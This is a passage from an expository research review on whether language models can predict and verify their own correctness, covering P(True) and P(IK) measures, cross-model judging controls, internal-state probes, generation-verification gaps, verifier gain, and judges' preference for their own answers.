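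Something close to their definition is still the most useful of the three for deciding whether to trust a model's grades. Comşa and Shanahan's definition would include reports that add nothing to what a reader can already see. Singh and colleagues' extra condition matters for claims about self-awareness, but for grading, a crude threshold that picked out the unreliable answers would work just as well as a representation of having guessed.

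All three definitions concern whether the report matches the internal state, and none requires that state to be a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct. A model could accurately report every narrow gap, but its reports wouldn't help grade its answers if the narrow-gap answers were right as often as the rest.

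## Can a model predict its own correctness better than another model can?

The simplest way to look for a useful signal inside a model is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, then check the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Much later work uses the two measures they defined.

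To measure P(True), the researchers first have the model answer a question. They then show it the question again, with its answer labelled as a proposed answer, and ask whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to A. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the model wrote the answer.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions. They then attached a small extra output to the model and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be correct.

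Both measures worked fairly well. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864. After training on trivia alone, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than the model's answers overall. But P(True) mostly stayed close to 50% unless the prompt included some graded examples.

### Why good calibration is not enough

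Kadavath and colleagues paid most attention to calibration. A judge is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other level. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y=1$ for a correct answer,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid c) = c.$$

A judge can meet this condition without distinguishing between answers. For example, it could give each of Gemma 3 27B's exam answers a 78.8% chance of being correct, matching Gemma's overall accuracy.

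The Anthropic models did better than that, as their AUCs show. But a high AUC isn't evidence of privileged access either, because an outside judge can also see much of what makes a question hard. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The increase was sensible, but an outside judge who saw the article would have raised its estimate too.

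Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general, so they ran an early version of the cross-model control. They used two models of 12 billion parameters with the same architecture but different training text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only model B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model was slightly more confident than the other on the questions that only it got right.

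### Swapping the judges

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, each with an AUC of 0.863.

Averaging over both directions allows for the possibility that one model is simply the better judge. Write $a_{J \to T}$ for the AUC when judge $J$ predicts the correctness of target $T$. The average lead that models A and B have on themselves is

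$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{A \to A} - a_{B \to A}) + (a_{B \to B} - a_{A \to B})\right].$$

If A is the better judge by the same amount whichever model is being judged, that amount raises the first bracket and lowers the second, so it cancels. Only the models' gain from judging themselves remains.

Xiao and colleagues published enough figures to calculate this for three more pairs. In the version of their experiment described earlier in which the judge sees only the question, they trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This near tie, the paper's best-known result, is limited evidence because Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so a judge that always predicted success would have scored about the same. The AUCs, 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen, are better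 evidence that both judges could tell easier questions from harder ones and that Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting its own correctness.

| Pair of models, judging from the question alone | First model's lead on itself | Second model's lead on itself | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, 12 billion parameters (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.013 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B (Xiao and colleagues) | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
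| Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (Xiao and colleagues) | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B (Xiao and colleagues) | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. That seems right for practical purposes, since a lead of 0.01 would not justify choosing a model as its own judge. All four averages are positive, which could reflect a very small advantage, but chance could also produce this result with about 3,500 test questions per comparison in the three later pairs.

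### When the judge can see the answer

When the judge can read the answer, the average falls below zero, to −0.017 for the two large models and −0.014 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, reached 0.875 on Llama's answers but only 0.838 on its own. This is probably because a model judging its own answers is prone to the same errors that produced them, which a different model may not make.

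Training might have hidden a natural ability. To check, Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge their own and each other's answers without training, using a form of P(True).

| Model that answered | AUC of its own verdicts | AUC of the best other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.844 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.695 | 0.823 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.819 (Qwen3 8B) |
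| Gemma 3 4B | 0.587 | 0.822 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.716 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Qwen3 8B was the best judge of every model, including itself, but it judged its own answers worse than any other model's. A test of Qwen3 8B alone would have shown a self-advantage of 0.078, which someone might have called introspection. Over the whole grid, the average AUC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others.

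An untrained P(True) can still be useful to someone who has only one model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The paper compared P(True) with the probability the model had already given its chosen option in a multiple-choice test, which takes less compute to obtain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, asking Qwen 2.5 7B whether its answer was correct raised the AUC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite popular misconceptions, the same model's gain was much smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667.

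Other models got worse. TinyLlama's AUC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, P(True) was slightly better or clearly worse than the signal that takes less compute, depending on how the request was worded.

The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. Phalod's main comparison averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in an option, so that long options would not be penalized for their length. Summing them instead often gave a signal at least as good as P(True), without a second query. Phalod therefore calls P(True) a conditional signal that should be tested for each model and task before use. He did not include a second model as judge, so any competent reader of the question and answer might have matched even the jump to 0.886.

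### How agreement hides an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues pointed out that a real advantage can stay hidden when models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they trained one probe on its own states and others on the states of the other two models. Another probe used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and does not write answers.

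On the full test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own states clearly beat the best outside source at predicting its correctness, and only on factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. They may capture more of the public information about a question, or they may contain private information about Gemma's own success that also predicts the other models' success because the models agree so often.

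An invented example shows how a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness can disappear from an overall score. Models A and B answer 100 questions and have the same result, right or wrong, on 80 of them. One probe reads A's internal states, another reads B's, and both predict which of A's answers are right. On the 80 shared results, each probe makes 68 correct predictions. On the other 20, A's states contain some information that B's lack, so the probe on A makes 12 correct predictions and the probe on B makes 10. The totals are 80 and 78, so a gap of 10 percentage points on those 20 questions shrinks to 2 points overall. Now suppose B also processes the questions slightly better, and its probe makes 70 correct predictions on the shared results instead of 68. Both totals are then 80, and the overall score no longer shows the advantage from A's extra information.

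The remedy is to score the probes only on the 20 disputed questions, as Ashuach and colleagues did. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because A is right on a disputed question exactly when B is wrong. A probe trained only on disputed questions could have learned to detect B's success from B's states and predict the opposite for A.

The self-advantage on factual questions, which was absent in maths, held for all nine combinations of target model and dataset. The researchers give it as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states close:

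$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{outside}}}.$$

The difference in AUC itself is smaller. It ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases, in a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen3 32B as another outside source. Working back from these figures gives AUCs on the disputed questions of about 0.48 to 0.56 for the outside probes and 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own probes. These figures are averages over layers, and the best single layer did better, with a lead of 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Even so, the probes were not much better than chance on the disputed questions, where private information would matter most.

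The test probably also exaggerates the lead, because B's private information can make the outside probe less accurate. If B's states contain a private sign that B will succeed, a probe trained on all the questions learns to use it to predict that A will succeed too, since that is usually true. But on the disputed questions, A fails whenever B succeeds, so the sign leads to wrong predictions. In the invented example, the probe on B might get 8 of the 20 right instead of 10. A gap would still show that at least one model has private information, because two probes that read only public information should do equally well.

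### Why facts and not maths

The lead on factual questions was absent in the early layers. It became reliable at roughly layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew with depth. Early layers mostly encode the wording of the text, which any model can process. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the later signal reflects an attempt to retrieve the fact, the result of which depends on what the model learned in training. Retrieval is a plausible source of private information, since two models can process a question about an obscure treaty equally well even if only one has stored the date.

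One of their additional tests supports a modest version of this. They removed everything from the questions except names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's states for the remaining words. These probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual sets. Much of what a probe detects therefore seems to be how familiar the model is with the people and things mentioned. Models trained on similar text are familiar with largely the same people and things, which would explain why little of the information is private to one model. The evidence is correlational, however, because nobody in this study altered the supposed retrieval signal to see whether the model's answers became better or worse.

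For maths, the lead stayed near zero at every depth on MATH, and on GSM1K the outside probes were mostly ahead. The researchers take this to mean that the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which is available to every model. Another possible reason is that the probes read the model's state at the end of the question, before the model wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working and before any slip in that working had happened. Factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, so much more of what decided them could already be present in that state. The maths result is good evidence that a model has no private information in advance about whether it will succeed, but it is weak evidence about what the model's states contain once it has finished.

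### What models say when asked

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied what models say about their own abilities, which probes do not cover. They asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems and compared the yes-or-no replies with how the models did. The models included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the problems came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming.

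Moran and Whiting first looked for patterns in the replies. Their method assumes that a model says "yes" when its hidden degree of confidence passes a threshold, which differs from model to model. On factual and legal questions, the hidden degrees of confidence mostly lay along one shared scale of difficulty, and the models differed mainly in where on that scale they stopped saying yes. The method's assumptions did not hold on the maths and programming benchmarks, and they treat those results as exploratory.

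The shared scale predicted success only roughly. On SQuAD, a reading test used here without its passages as a general-knowledge quiz, a question's place on the scale correlated at 0.59 with how well the models did on it. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the analysis left out questions that nearly all models got right, nearly all got wrong, or nearly all gave the same answer to.

Their test for model-specific knowledge compares models two at a time. If models have such knowledge, then when A predicts that it can solve a problem and B predicts that it cannot, A should be more likely than B to succeed. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 when the difference in confidence always matches the difference in performance and 0 when they are unrelated. The average $\tau$ was 0.037 on the SQuAD questions, 0.025 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and 0.072 on the MATH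 problems.

Even these small values are partly misleading, because a weak model that always predicts it will be wrong will seem well informed next to a strong model that always predicts it will be right, although neither distinguishes between questions. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's assessment of itself describes Gemini's performance about as well as it describes Claude's.

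Models trained to reason at length were the exception. When asked whether they could solve a maths problem, many of them tried to solve it and reported how the attempt had gone. The link between confidence and performance was concentrated in pairs where only one model had this training, with a median $\tau$ of 0.129. Where both had it, the link was not statistically significant. This is close to what Evans described, because the model answers a question about itself by looking at the problem. That is a good way to decide whether to attempt a problem, but another able model could try the problem too.

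Moran and Whiting also gave the models a better chance to predict their own success. They asked one representative model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with the share of all the models that had said yes when asked once. The group's share predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the group's AUC was 0.750 and the model's own was 0.622. In the seventh case, GPT-4o on a broad knowledge test, the two were nearly equal.

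These results are consistent with those of Ashuach and colleagues if models have a faint private signal about facts but don't express it in their statements. They would also be consistent if the statements expressed it faintly, because a yes or no discards so much detail that an advantage of 0.02 in AUC could easily disappear.

There is more direct evidence that a model's statements can leave out information contained in its token probabilities. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters, identify food in photographs that he had degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, even in one where its accuracy fell to 22%. The average probability it gave the tokens in its answer was usually a much better guide to whether the answer was correct.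 With strong glare, for example, that probability had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence.

The study's most striking figures, AUCs of 0.92 and 0.49 on undamaged photographs, are less reliable because the model was 99% accurate on 100 images, so both depend on about one mistake. In the darkest photographs, where the model made many mistakes, neither signal predicted correctness well (0.62 and 0.68). Ferdous did not test whether a second model's probabilities would have done as well.

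Larger models do not all have this problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models from different families on 100 trivia questions. These figures rest on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

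On a less familiar task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that stated confidence was a much better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right. Six frontier models tried to work out people's ages from their written answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 88%. How well stated confidence tracks correctness evidently varies a great deal, and a high AUC on trivia does not carry over to other work. Overconfidence may add to the problem when the answer appears in the assistant's own turn of the conversation.

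### Judges that learn from the record

An outside judge can do far better than stated confidence if it has studied how models fail. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on answers from seven others, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, each labelled as correct or incorrect. It reads the question and the answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct. On 1,953 new answers from the same seven models its AUC was 0.863, while the models' own stated confidence had 0.610. (A summary in the paper gives 0.88 against 0.65, but in its results table the second figure belongs to stated confidence combined with the length of the answer.)

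The comparison is uneven because Pinocchio was trained on thousands of graded answers and the models stating their confidence were not. An untrained language model judging the same answers scored an AUC of only 0.532, worse than the models' own stated confidence, so Pinocchio's advantage clearly did not come from being an outside judge. Pinocchio was also given labels naming the benchmark and the model that answered, and without them its AUC falls to 0.813. With such labels, a judge can give an answer from a very hard test a low score without reading it.

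Pinocchio's predictions do depend on the answers, though. On 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong, it ranked the correct answers higher, which it could not have done from the question alone. It wasn't just relying on hesitant language, since removing every "maybe" and "I think" barely changed its score. It also averaged an AUC of 0.814 on 13 models that had contributed nothing to its training.

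A fair test would train models on their own records in the same way, and Xiao and colleagues came closest to running one. They trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether its own answers were correct, and it reached an AUC of 0.835. Another copy of Qwen3 8B, trained on the records of eight models including itself, reached 0.867. This second copy also reached 0.849 on Llama 3 70B's answers, while Llama's own P(True), without training, reached only 0.584.

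The general judge had an advantage here too, since it was trained on eight times as many graded answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of judge until they stopped improving, this time with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the gap narrowed, but the general judge still led by 0.912 to 0.894. The gap should have reversed if a model's own record contained useful information that other models' records could not replace.

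They also measured which information the general judge was using. Given only the question, it predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUC of 0.781. Seeing which option Llama had chosen raised this to 0.852, and seeing the full response raised it to 0.890. When the judge saw the question and the chosen option but not the name of the model that had answered, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.847. Most of what the judge needed was in the question, the answer and its wording, which an outsider can read.

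## Checking finished answers: a model's own and other models'

A model can usefully check its own work without having any information that an outside judge lacks. Solving a sudoku may take many attempts, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and blocks. So a model that fills in a grid wrongly may find the mistake afterwards, as may any other model that sees the grid.

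A second look also adds computation. The checker sees the whole answer from the start and can write out more reasoning about it. Students catch mistakes in their exam papers the same way, and this isn't usually considered introspection. A gain in accuracy from self-verification is therefore not evidence of privileged access without a control in which another model checks the same answers.

### The generation-verification gap

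Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much checking can add. A generator $f$ writes many answers to each question, a verifier $g$ scores them, and the experimenter keeps the answers with high scores. With $J(f)$ for the average accuracy of all the answers and $J(f_g)$ for the average accuracy after filtering, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

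When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures how much self-verification helps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler version, which is positive if picking one of several answers gives the right one more often than writing a single answer does.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that had not yet been trained as assistants. On four-by-four sudokus, Qwen2 72B got 8.8% right, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version got 2.1% right and gained nothing from filtering, so a model can be unable to perform a check that is easy in principle. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point at every model size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. The researchers had expected this, because checking a date takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

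Later work complicates the result for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with old share prices and basketball scores. When an event had received little coverage, they could often verify the figure but not recall it.

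The two findings are compatible, I would expect any reader to notice, once one looks at where the wrong answers came from.

Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers, one true and one false, but in the trivia test each model judged answers it had written. A model tends to write answers to which it assigns a high probability, so its own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject than wrong answers from elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained to replace an old fact with a new one gave the new answer but still accepted both, so such a model would approve its own outdated answers.

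### Early failures, and what training changed

In 2023, several groups doubted that models could correct themselves at all. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. The models struggled, and some became less accurate.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested self-correction on graph colouring, where the solver colours a set of points so that no two connected points match. The task should have favoured self-correction, because finding a colouring can be very hard but checking one only means going through the connections. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the work to other reasoning and planning tasks. These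 studies also found that models had trouble correcting their own mistakes.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), concluded that self-correction works when the model has reliable outside feedback or has been trained for it on a large scale. Models had more trouble finding errors than fixing them.

Training has since improved error-finding in some areas. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to work through a program step by step and predict its output. They used competition problems, which usually come with a few example tests. The trained model wrote a program and predicted its output on each test without seeing the expected output. It then compared the predicted and expected outputs and decided whether to submit the program or rewrite it.

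On one set of problems, 57.8% of the model's first attempts passed the hidden tests, compared with 63.2% of its final submissions. Between the two, it repaired 10.4% of the programs and broke 5.0%. A version trained only to solve problems reached 60.8%, so checking added 2.4 points over ordinary training. The same procedure lowered untrained models' scores on their first submission. Qwen3 32B lost 10.6 points on this set and 20.1 on another, apparently because it mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback.

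A trained model did not need to have written a program to judge it. When Maimon and colleagues gave one programs written by Qwen3 32B, it predicted 86.1% of the outputs correctly, about as well as trained models did on their own programs. It also picked out Qwen's better programs almost as reliably as running them would have.

### What a check is worth

A judge that accepts everything can score well on accuracy, so *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different measure, verifier gain. This is the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's accuracy.

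Let $p$ be the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} - p.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers passes 54 of them. If its false positive rate is 50%, it also passes 20 of the 40 wrong answers, so 54 of the 74 accepted answers (73%) are right, a gain of 13 points over the model's original 60%. If its false positive rate is 75%, it passes 30 wrong answers, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, and the gain is about 4 points. At 90% the gain is zero, because the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

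Verifier gain is meant to predict what happens when a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. The prediction is exact if every question is equally hard. If the model always got the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong, trying again would not help, but a user could still use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to distrust. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on 144 pairs of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it matched the results well.

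### Thirty-seven models and their relatives

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from sudoku and competition maths to general knowledge. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Each judge checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as a larger Qwen3 checking a smaller one), and answers from other families. Checking answers from other families gave the largest gains, and checking its own answers gave the smallest.

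Better solvers were not better at improving their own answers. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family than weaker solvers did, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Similarly, training Qwen3 models to reason raised their accuracy by an average of 35.4 points but made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-verification.

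Lu and colleagues think that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. They measured the similarity of two models' solutions by turning the text into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their solutions were more similar to the solver's. Across model families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

They also suggest that the gains from self-verification may be small because reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Counting these phrases doesn't show whether the checks worked. But if they did, the errors left in the final answer are those the model missed, and it would probably miss them again on a second check. This could produce a high false positive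 rate without any bias towards familiar reasoning. To distinguish this explanation from such a bias, researchers would have to compare answers that a model wrote with and without its usual checking.

Differences in solver strength make the averages harder to interpret. When a strong model verifies itself, it sees only a strong model's answers, but its cross-family average includes answers from much weaker models. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones gains 13 points on a solver that is 60% accurate, but only 4 on one that is 90% accurate. Strong models' mistakes also tend to be harder to spot. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator. Some of the apparent benefit of checking across families could therefore come from strong judges catching weak solvers' obvious mistakes.

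Gains were also larger on maths, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science or general knowledge, where a judge needs roughly the same knowledge as the solver. They were small on matrix multiplication too, since the obvious way to check the product is to recompute it.

### Six judges and one another's mistakes

A cleaner way to test whether a model judges its own answers worse than other models do is to show every judge the same set of answers known to be wrong. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own wrong answers and the other five models' in a fresh context, with nothing to indicate who wrote them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

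Some judges are lenient with everyone, and some models make mistakes that fool everyone. To allow for both, the researchers fitted a model of the form

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v\,[v = g] + \dots$$

Here $a_v$ is the leniency of judge $v$, $b_g$ is how convincing the errors of model $g$ are, and $c_d$ adjusts for the dataset. The terms omitted here allow for differences between individual questions and answers. The term $s_v$ applies only when the judge wrote the answer, so it measures any difference in how the judge treats its own mistakes that the other terms don't explain.

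For all six judges, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the judge had written it, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. If a judge would accept a wrong answer from another model 60% of the time, the smallest of these increases would raise that rate to 78% for an answer of its own, and the largest would raise it to 93%.

The judges might have favoured their own answers whether right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, a judge's own answers had an advantage of about 10 points when they were right and 18 points when they were wrong. This extra leniency towards errors was statistically significant on average but varied between judges. It was 26 points for Gemma 4, while three of the six judges showed almost no difference or the opposite pattern. The preference for a model's own answers is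 well supported in these data, but the claim that it is stronger for wrong answers is less secure. The judges were not told who had written the answers in either experiment, so these effects are separate from any change in rating caused by labelling an answer as the judge's own.

These were small models, poorly suited to the task. When they checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on ordinary images. The effect may not be as large for stronger models or for text.

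### Why the same weights miss the same errors

To test whether seeing the proposed answer had misled the judges, Jin and colleagues also hid it and had the same model solve the problem again. When the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. Under stricter scoring, only about 8% of the new answers were correct. Most of the original mistakes were ones the model tended to repeat, not accidents of sampling.

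This puts a self-judge at a disadvantage, as an invented example shows. A model gets 60% of questions right and checks each answer by solving the problem again and seeing whether the results match. If it repeats 90% of its right answers and 79% of its wrong ones, its verifier gain is about 3 points.

Now a second model does the checking in the same way. It also gets 60% of the questions right, but not all the same ones. It solves 80% of those the first model got right and 30% of those the first model got wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The second model therefore accepts 80% of the right answers but only 42% of the wrong ones, and the gain is about 14 points. An outsider of equal ability can be a much better judge because it makes different mistakes.

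That advantage depends on how different the models' mistakes are. The 60% in the example comes from a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarises. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that trend continues, replacing a self-judge with another leading model will help less than it would if the two models' errors were unrelated.

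Changing the check can also make a model a better judge. Jin and colleagues had each model find the visual detail that would decide between its answer and a rival one, then look for that detail in the image with both answers hidden. Without changing the weights, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%. Even so, the average of the judges' success rates on right and wrong answers was only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

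### Errors that are hard for everyone

A model may miss its own mistakes just because they are hard to see. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example from olympiad mathematics in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and experts marked all 1,860 steps as right or wrong. A step counted as wrong if it used a theorem improperly or built on an earlier mistake.

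Gemini was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, smaller than in its own, so Gemini's wrong steps were apparently harder to detect, and its result doesn't show a blind spot for its own work. Claude's wrong steps were the easiest to detect.

Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. This could mean that Gemini follows its own style of argument more easily, or that it is more lenient towards it.

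Pandit and colleagues also compared how often each model labelled its own steps correctly with how often the steps were correct. Labelling accuracy was usually higher, which they took as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that approves every step is right exactly as often as the steps are, and one that flips a coin is expected to score higher than the solver on any solution that is mostly wrong. The result does suggest that the models caught some errors, but the two figures are not comparable measures of solving and checking.

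Weak judges in this study approved nearly everything. The study's published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about a tenth of the wrong ones. A judge like this is of little use, whether it is checking its own solution or another model's.

### Does a second reviewer help?

Song tested reviewers on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 items in Korean (ten each of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and each contained five planted errors. Reviewers listed the problems they found, and a program matched their lists against the planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

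| Condition | Reviewer and what it saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SR | The same model, in the conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| SR2 | The same model, reviewing a second time | 21.7% |
| SA | The same model in a new session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| CCR | The same model in a new session, with the work only | 28.6% |
| XMR-GPT | GPT-5.4, with the original request | 32.3% |
| XMR-GPT-R | GPT-5.4, with the work only | 32.1% |
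| XMR-GePro-R | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the work only | 29.0% |
| XMR-Ge-R | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the work only | 27.0% |

CCR stands for cross-context review and XMR for cross-model review. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over CCR was not statistically significant, whether or not GPT-5.4 saw the original request. The comparison used only 30 items, so it does not show that the two reviewers were equally good.

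The reviewers found partly different errors. In one run, CCR found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4, seeing only the work, found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two CCR reviews together found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so adding GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer.

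This experiment provides little evidence about whether a model misses its own mistakes, because the errors were planted. The logs indicate that Claude inserted them on instruction, in separate sessions. The errors that shared weights should make hard to see are those a model makes while believing it is right. The automatic matching may also have penalised CCR, since it searched for Korean keywords and many of CCR's reviews in that run were in English.

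### When the outsider is simply stronger

As in the experiments on predicting correctness, an outside model may judge answers better than the model that wrote them only because it is more capable. Swapping the two models' roles tests this. If each model judges the other's answers better than the model that wrote them does, a difference in capability cannot explain both results.

A judge that can't find the errors gains nothing from being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which comes from another developer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. A capable model from another family is usually the best judge. But if the only outside model available is much weaker, the model that wrote the answer may well be the better checker, especially when it can test the answer without solving the whole problem again.

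## How authorship changes a verdict

Jin and colleagues did not tell their judges who had written each answer, but the judges still accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. In ordinary use, a model often has a clear sign that it wrote the text it is judging. Authorship can then affect the verdict in three ways.

Suppose a model has written a paragraph about the Treaty of Tordesillas and a user asks the model to rate it. The model may rate the paragraph highly because it would choose much the same words again. This is self-preference, and it can occur when nothing indicates who the author is. The model may also be more lenient because the paragraph appears in the assistant's turn of the conversation, where its own output normally goes. This is self-attribution bias. Finally, the user may write "you wrote this", and that label may raise the rating.

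Self-preference is the hardest of these to measure because researchers have to compare verdicts on different texts, and one text may really be better. For the other two, they can keep the text the same and change only how the conversation presents it.

### Recognising familiar text

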